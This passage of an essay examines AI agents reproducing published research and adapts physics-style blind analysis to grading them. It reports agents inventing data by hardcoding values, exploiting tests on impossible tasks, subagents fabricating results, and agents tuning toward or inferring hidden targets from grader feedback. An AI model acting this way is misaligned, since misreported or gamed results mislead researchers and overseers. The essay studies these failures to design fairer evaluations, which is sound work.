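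The 23% is not an estimate of how many papers are wrong, because a low rate of false rejections could produce the same figure. The logbooks covered 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper. If agents had tested all of them and wrongly rejected 1.6% at random, 23% of the papers would have had at least one false rejection.

The organizers therefore rechecked every claimed falsification, according to Salunkhe and colleagues. Abid reports that some of the falsifications were wrong, but others exposed real problems, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a program that did not compute the quantity its paper described. In another case, padding (filler added to make texts the same length) had distorted the evaluation. The organizers contacted researchers about the findings, and some confirmed the errors and began to correct their papers.

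Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A commenter replying to ProCreations, the contest's runner-up, examined these conflicts using the public records. ProCreations' agents had falsified 267 claims, about 14% of those they tested, but other participants' agents had verified 142 of those 267. The winner's agents had falsified 160 claims, about 8% of those they tested.

One of the conflicts resembles the uneven checking described earlier. A mathematical result in one paper was supposed to hold for values up to and including two-thirds. The runner-up's agent tested two-thirds itself in 60 variations and found that the result failed there. Another participant's agent tested mostly values well inside the range, where the result held. It also tried 0.66, where the result failed, but it attributed the failure to slow convergence and reported the claim as verified. The judge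 accepted both logbooks because it graded each on the evidence in that logbook.

It was reasonable to suspect slow convergence, but an agent that suspects it should check by running the calculation for longer. Offering the same score for a falsification evidently did not stop an agent from explaining away a disagreement.

Equal scores can also encourage agents to look for easy falsifications. In *Falsification logbook*, an agent reports that all six claims it examined in a paper on relational reasoning were false. It did this in a few seconds by recalculating figures from the paper's tables, without running any language model. One drop reported as 45% came out as 35%. If the arithmetic is right, these corrections are useful, and they would earn as many points as six long experiments.

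Toy tests could also earn points. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena examined a paper on processing long texts by giving a language model ten maths problems. The logbook labels the work as toy-scale and includes an estimate that it will earn two points. The label is honest, but a test like this is unlikely to reveal an error in the paper.

People chose the papers and directed the agents, so the contest does not show what agents would do alone. It required detailed records of the agents' steps only for the special prizes, so some logbooks may leave out failed attempts.

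### Invented data

Some agents invent data instead of reporting a failure. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write code from scratch for 30 physics papers and submit the resulting data. Researchers at Peking University had first reproduced every result, so an agent's failure did not mean that the result was irreproducible. The best agent scored 34%, and no agent completed a whole task successfully.

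In several tasks, an agent wrote a plausible simulation that crashed, ran too slowly or failed to converge. It then filled the required data files with values from a simplified formula, numbers typed into the code or a curve adjusted by hand. In one case, the agent produced its figures from exponential curves whose decay rates it had set in advance, although it appeared to have written a complete simulation of a quantum system. Some of the values were wrong by several powers of ten.

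The instructions forbade agents to type results into the code. Qiu and colleagues think the agents gradually lost track of this rule during long tasks. The scoring may also have contributed, since 5% of the score depended on whether the agent produced all the required files with plausible contents. But most of the score depended on accurate data, so inventing values was a poor way to earn points.

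These agents produced something that looked like a finished result when they had none. They were not tuning, because their invented numbers were often far from the published ones. Invented data would be harder to detect in a task with a single known target, because an agent could invent a number close to it. Qiu and colleagues do not report how often agents invented data, and they tested models from early 2026, so newer models may do it less.

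### Tests that no honest program can pass

A wrong target creates a conflict between following the instructions and getting a high score. Researchers have studied a similar conflict in programming by giving agents tests that contradict the specification. Suppose the specification asks for a function that rounds 2.5 up to 3, but the test expects 2. An agent can follow the specification, fail the test and report the contradiction. To pass, it has to either break the specification, for example by adding a special case for 2.5, or tamper with the test.

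When a task is impossible to complete honestly, any pass is evidence of cheating, and nobody has to guess what the agent intended. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite experiments by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini in which agents exploited the tests on such tasks. For some agents, getting a passing score can evidently matter more than following a clear written instruction, even when honest work cannot earn that score.

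Impossible tests are an imperfect comparison for reproduction, because an agent can see that a specification and a test contradict each other but gets no such warning when a published number is wrong. An agent that refuses to cheat on an impossible test could still tune its work to match a wrong number, because doing so would not require breaking an explicit rule.

### Agents that gave up their own claims

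The best evidence of honest reporting comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave agents six days to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers read the raw records and all the code, and found no sign that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented results. One agent compared its method with a rival, with equal training for both, and the result overturned the agent's own main claim. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with a different model, that agent also reported a negative finding.

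The main agents delegated some of the work to other agents, which invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agents caught all five cases before the final draft. They had specific instructions to check the delegated work, so this is not evidence that agents check one another without being told to.

The agents had no published number to match, and they could still write a paper about a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues also note that the agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards negative findings once their first ideas had failed.

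The agents also accepted negative findings too easily. In one project, the agent was looking for a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no such method could work, although it had about 110 hours left. When a later test on a second model seemed to contradict this conclusion, the agent checked the test's statistics and found an error, but it had not checked the tests that supported its conclusion as carefully. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper and reviewed the agent's version, called the step from a few failed attempts to a general conclusion "a huge leap". An agent that declares a published result false after one weak attempt to reproduce it makes the same mistake.

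## How far hiding the answer prevents tuning

A person or an agent can check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones only if they know which results are welcome. Blind analysis removes that knowledge because the analysts fix every choice before they see the final answer.

Frank Dunnington, who later reviewed the measurements of the electron charge, hid the answer from himself when he measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio in the early 1930s. To calculate the ratio, he needed the angle between his electron source and his detector. According to *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005), he asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and worked without the exact figure until he had finished everything else. Dunnington warned that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value" by looking for the corrections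 that move a result in the desired direction.

### A secret offset, step by step

The technician who measured the density of oil could have done the same with a colleague's help. Before she calculated anything, the colleague would pick a random number, here −0.013, and set up her spreadsheet to add it to every density. The technician would also write down which checks she would make and promise to publish the result, whatever it was.

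Her first average is 0.925, but the offset makes it appear as 0.912, so she cannot tell whether the real figure is above or below the handbook's 0.916. Correcting for the flask lowers the displayed figure to 0.907, and correcting for the temperature lowers it to 0.904. In the open measurement she stopped here because she had reached 0.917. Now she has no such reason to stop, so she continues down her list to the air bubbles and the lift of the air, which bring the figure up to 0.907. The colleague reveals the offset, she removes it, and she publishes 0.920, the true density.

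If she had never thought of the bubbles or the lift, she would have published 0.917 again. The offset only keeps the handbook value from influencing how long she looks for errors, and she still has to find them herself.

The offset has to be large. If the technician knew that it was at most 0.002, a reading of 0.925 would still tell her that she was above the handbook. Klein and Roodman recommend a random distribution wide enough to cover earlier measurements and predictions. They describe how KTeV, an experiment on the decay of particles called kaons, also hid the sign:

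hidden value = (+1 or −1) × real value + C

With the sign hidden, the physicists could not tell whether a correction had raised or lowered their result. They aimed for an error bar of 1 to 2 units and drew the secret offset, C, from a distribution about 60 units wide. They had to reveal the sign early to finish estimating their systematic errors, but removed the offset only a week before they announced the result.

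Analysts should also decide beforehand what to do if the answer looks wrong. BenZvi says that physicists commonly remove an offset and get nonsense because they forgot a correction. He advises them to have a written plan for such cases, fix the mistake, and say publicly that they fixed it after seeing the answer. Klein and Roodman agree that nobody should publish a result known to be wrong just because the analysis was blind. A group in Irvine, California, that tested Newton's law of gravity was stricter, publishing its blind result first and its later improvements separately.

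### Other things to hide

An offset works badly when the result is a count, because anyone can count the events. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, which measured neutrinos from the Sun, therefore added an unknown number of false events to its data and removed an unknown fraction of all events, between 20% and 40%. This meant the physicists could not have steered the new result towards the observatory's earlier one. Klein and Roodman report that the earlier measurement was 5.09 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second and the blind one was 4.90 million, well within the error bars.

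When physicists search for a rare event, they can hide the part of the data where it would appear until they have fixed their cuts. They can also choose the cuts using one part of the data and apply them unchanged to the rest. Klein and Roodman calculate how little tuning it takes to create a false discovery. Suppose 2,500 background events pass through ten cuts, each of which should keep 90% of them. If the experimenter tunes each cut to keep 1% more than it should, the surplus looks like a signal of about three standard deviations.

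BenZvi gives a real example of split data. Starting in the 1980s, several groups reported narrow peaks in the energies of electrons and positrons produced when heavy nuclei collide. In 1996 the EPOS collaboration tuned its cuts on half of its data until a peak stood out. When it applied the same cuts to the other half, the peak was absent.

The social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter proposed in 2015 that biologists, psychologists and social scientists adopt blind analysis. PsyPost's *‘Blind analysis’ could reduce bias in social science, biology research* (2015) reports that Perlmutter suggested a version that needs no special software, in which a colleague shuffles the group labels so that the analyst can clean the data without knowing which group received the treatment.

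### Fairbank's quarks

Klein and Roodman compared about 80 measurements of four particle properties with the average available when each was published, and again with the 2004 average. Chi-squared was 131 around the earlier averages and 250 around the 2004 ones, where about 83 would be normal. The measurements were therefore closer to the values the experimenters could have looked up than to the better values that came later. But a fault shared by the experiments could also explain this pattern, so Klein and Roodman could not prove that physicists needed blind analysis.

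A more direct test compares the same data with and without blinding, and William Fairbank's group at Stanford came close to running one. Like Morpurgo, Fairbank was looking for the fractional charges of free quarks. His group levitated small niobium spheres and measured the charge on each. After twelve years of work, they announced evidence of fractional charges on two spheres (*Stanford group shows apparent evidence for quarks*, Physics Today, 1977).

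Jeng lists three of the group's charges, in units of the electron's charge: −0.343 ± 0.011, +0.001 ± 0.033 and +0.328 ± 0.007. Each is within one error bar of −1/3, 0 or +1/3. Other experimenters could not find free quarks, and some people suspected that the group's expectations had influenced its complicated calculations. The group then added a random offset to the original data, recalculated the charges, and removed the offset at the end. The new values were +0.189 ± 0.02 and +0.253 ± 0.02.

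The blind charges are four and seven error bars below a third, so the close agreement with the quark model had disappeared. BenZvi attributes the original result to unconscious selection, and the change makes that likely. However, the blind charges are also more than nine error bars above zero, and no major theory predicts them, so the experiment still had an error that blinding could not remove. A note in the Particle Data Group's *Quark Density* listing says that in 1988 Phillips, who had co-written one of Fairbank's papers, reported a subtle magnetic effect that could explain the apparent fractional charges.

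### The muon's hidden clock

Physicists at Fermilab used two layers of blinding to measure the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. They could have anchored on an earlier measurement at Brookhaven, which had an error bar of 0.54 parts per million, or on the theoretical prediction of the time, which was about 3.5 standard deviations from the Brookhaven result.

Muons circulate in a magnetic ring, and the direction of their spin rotates slightly faster than they do. The experiment measures the difference between the two frequencies by recording when the muons decay, so it depends on a clock. *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) explains that the clock's rate was secretly altered by an offset in the range of 25 parts per million, which only two people outside the collaboration knew. If the clock is 20 parts per million slower than the analysts assume, every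 frequency they calculate is 20 parts per million too high. This error is far larger than the disagreement between the Brookhaven measurement and the theory.

Each analysis group also added its own software offset, so that their results could not drift towards one another. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) describes how each group chose a phrase, which a program converted into a random offset of up to about 24 parts per million without displaying it. The same phrase always gave the same offset, so a group could repeat its analysis and compare the results.

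*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports corrections to the final dataset that moved the result by 572 parts per billion in total, about four times the error bar, so there was much room for adjustment. Shortly before the end, all the groups switched to a common secret offset and compared their answers. This exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses in the final average, and fixing them changed those results by only a few parts per billion. The collaboration then froze everything and learned the clock's true rate.

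The first Fermilab result strongly confirmed Brookhaven's, as Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) recall in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, and later Fermilab results agreed with the first. Brookhaven's analysts had also worked blind, with separate secret offsets for the spin frequency and the magnetic field. Because both teams worked blind, neither could have stopped its analysis when the answer looked right, so their agreement is much better evidence than the agreement among unblinded measurements in earlier decades. However, both teams used the same kind of storage ring and might still share an error.

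### Repeating a measurement of gravity

A recent measurement of the gravitational constant, G, is the closest case in physics to an AI agent reproducing a paper. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures had published values of G that were significantly higher than those of other laboratories. It had used a torsion balance, which measures how far the pull of nearby masses twists a thin suspended strip. In 2016 it shipped the balance to NIST, where Stephan Schlamminger's team set out to repeat the measurement.

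Schlamminger knew the French value and worried that he might unconsciously skew his result to match it. He asked a colleague, Patrick Abbott, to subtract a secret number from the weights of some of the masses. Abbott put the number in an envelope. Schlamminger planned to open the envelope in 2022 but decided not to at the last minute because he realized he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He could not know whether correcting for this would bring him closer to the French value.

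He opened the envelope during a conference talk on 11 July 2024. To agree with the French result, the secret number had to be fairly large and negative, and it was negative but too large. The published value, 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, is 0.0235% below the French one. Blinding prevented the team from making corrections until their result agreed with the original, though it did not cause the disagreement.

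The team then analysed the experiment for two more years with the answer visible. In NIST's catalogue, the abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives a value about one error bar lower, 6.67366 ± 0.00020. NIST does not explain the difference. A team that continues its analysis after opening the envelope should publish both the value it had then and the final one, so that readers can see what changed.

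The blind result may also be wrong. The team measured G with copper and sapphire masses, both by letting the balance twist freely and by holding it still with an electric force. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, finds that the four results disagree by much more than their error bars allow, with a Birge ratio of about 2.9 instead of 1. When the balance was held still, the copper and sapphire results differed by about 150 parts per million, although their stated errors were 23 and 38. The free measurements also gave a slightly larger twisting force than the others, by roughly the same absolute amount each time, which suggests an unidentified fault. Since NIST used the French balance, a fault in it could have affected both laboratories, and hiding the result behind a secret number would not reveal it.

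### Hiding the target from an agent

Physicists usually know the published value and hide their own result. With an agent, it is easier to hide the published value and let the agent see its own result, because it has to read its output to find out whether the code works. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that blinding needs at least two parties, one to hide the information and one to analyse the data. For agents, the grader can hide the published value.

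The grader keeps the target on a separate machine and blanks it wherever it appears in the agent's copy of the paper, as Kohler and colleagues did with their tables. Before the agent starts, the developer fixes the tolerance and the number of submissions the grader will score, ideally one. The system saves every run, including failures. Only the grader compares the submitted number with the target, and an auditor like the one in *RECLAIM* can check that the number came from a real computation.

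The image-classification example shows how this changes the agent's incentives. As before, the tolerance is half a point and one target in ten is two points too high.

| What the agent does | Match if the target is right | Match if it is too high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the target and stops at its first match in twenty runs | over 99% | 71% | 97% |
| Cannot see the target and submits one run | 38% | 6% | 35% |
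| Cannot see the target and submits the average of twenty runs | 97% | 0% | 88% |
| Cannot see the target and submits the highest of twenty runs | 0.1% | 63% | 6% |

Extra runs help the agent tune when it can see the target, but if the target is hidden, the agent does best to use them for a more accurate average, as a careful researcher would.

But the last row shows that an agent that always submits its luckiest run would match 63% of the inflated figures without seeing any of them. This strategy scores worse than honest averaging only because most of the targets are right. If more than about 60% of the papers were inflated by two points, it would score better. Even when the target is hidden, an agent is rewarded for predicting what the paper reports, so in a field where researchers habitually publish their best run, agents could learn to submit theirs.

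### One number for debugging and another for the score

Hiding every published number makes it harder to find bugs. Klein and Roodman repeat a physicist's story about searching for a rare pion decay. His team was misled by an earlier experiment that had put the rate below about one in a million, so they concentrated on removing background events. Then they heard that another laboratory had seen the decay at about one in ten thousand. Prompted by this result, he changed one setting and found a signal that he could have seen on the first day.

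A compromise is to show the agent one published value and score it on another, much as EPOS tuned on half its data and tested on the rest. Suppose the image-classification paper reports 76.0% for a standard model and 82.0% for its new method. The protocol could run as follows:

1. The grader shows the agent the 76.0% and hides the 82.0%. It sets a tolerance of half a point for each and allows one scored submission.
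2. The agent runs the standard model and gets 71.2%. It finds that it has scaled the images wrongly, fixes this and gets 75.8%. It may run the standard model as often as it likes, but the system records every run.
3. The agent settles every choice the paper leaves open for the new method, including how many runs to average, and sends its code and settings to the grader. After this it cannot change them.
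4. The frozen code runs the new method five times and gets 79.6%, 80.4%, 80.1%, 79.7% and 80.2%. The agent submits the average, 80.0%.
5. The grader compares this with 82.0% and records a miss. If the agent later discovers a bug, it can file a second result marked as late, but the first one stays on the record.

The known value serves as a calibration check, so a miss on the hidden value is more informative than usual. Suppose agents that have passed this check miss the hidden value 15% of the time when it is correct and 95% of the time when it is wrong. A miss then lowers the probability that the hidden value is correct from 90% to 59%, compared with 86% for a single miss in the earlier example. That would justify a closer look at the paper.

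As with any calibration, the two values should depend on the same code but preferably come from different papers. If one mistake had raised both of this paper's figures by two points, an agent that tuned its standard model to reach the inflated 76.0% could use the same choices for the new method and also match the inflated 82.0%.

The agent should also be unable to guess the hidden value from the visible one. New methods nearly always beat the standard model in the paper that introduces them, so an agent that sees the standard model's 76.0% can expect the new method's result to be a few points higher. Choosing the hidden value at random from all the results in the paper would make guessing harder.

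### Leaks

A model may be able to give the hidden number without any analysis, because the paper was in its training data. The developer can ask the model for the number before giving it any data, and drop the papers for which it answers correctly. This check will miss some cases, since a model that can't produce a result when asked can still identify it as the published one when it appears.

A better defence, modelled on Abbott's method, is to alter the data. Suppose a social-science paper reports that each extra year of schooling raises a test score by 0.50 points. The grader secretly multiplies all the test scores by 1.3. An agent that runs the analysis faithfully gets 0.65, which the grader divides by 1.3 to recover 0.50. An agent that copies the published figure from memory, or tunes its analysis until it gets 0.50, ends up with 0.38 after the same division. The method only works where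 the effect of the change is predictable, and the altered data must still look plausible, so a test marked out of 100 cannot have scores of 120.

An agent can also work out the target from its scores. If the grader reports how far off each submission was, two submissions can be enough. For example, if 80.0 is 2.0 points away and 81.0 is 1.0 point away, the target must be 82.0. A pass or fail reveals less, but an agent with twenty scored submissions can submit up to twenty different runs and stop when one passes. Its chance of matching the wrong target is then 71%, the same as if it could see the number.

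Training with a match reward has a similar problem, even if the agent never sees its score. Each time the model trains on a paper, the reward reinforces attempts that came close to the target. After enough repetitions, the model may learn which choices lead to the target, or memorize the number itself. Using each paper only a few times would limit this but require many more papers.

### Errors that blinding leaves in place

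Klein and Roodman stress that blind analysis solves only one problem, the influence of the experimenter's expectations. An agent that runs a paper's released code will reproduce any mistake in it, whether or not the agent can see the target. Withholding the code helps because the agent then has to write its own, but it may still use the same faulty data.

Hiding a wrong published value also does not correct it. An agent that does the analysis faithfully and gets a different result still receives no reward, while one that reaches the published value by luck still receives the full reward. If the errors in papers are unpredictable, this mostly adds noise to training, because no strategy can exploit them. If the errors tend to go in one direction, training will favour agents that anticipate them.

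Blinding makes wrong targets easier to find. If agents can see the target, their results may cluster around it even when it is wrong, but if it is hidden, the results should cluster around whatever the method really produces. Suppose forty independent attempts average 80.0% with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. The standard error of the average is then 0.16 points, and a target of 82.0% is more than twelve standard errors away. The developer should then suspect the target and remove it from training until someone has checked the paper. Attempts by copies of the same model are not fully independent, though, because they could all have misread the same ambiguous sentence.
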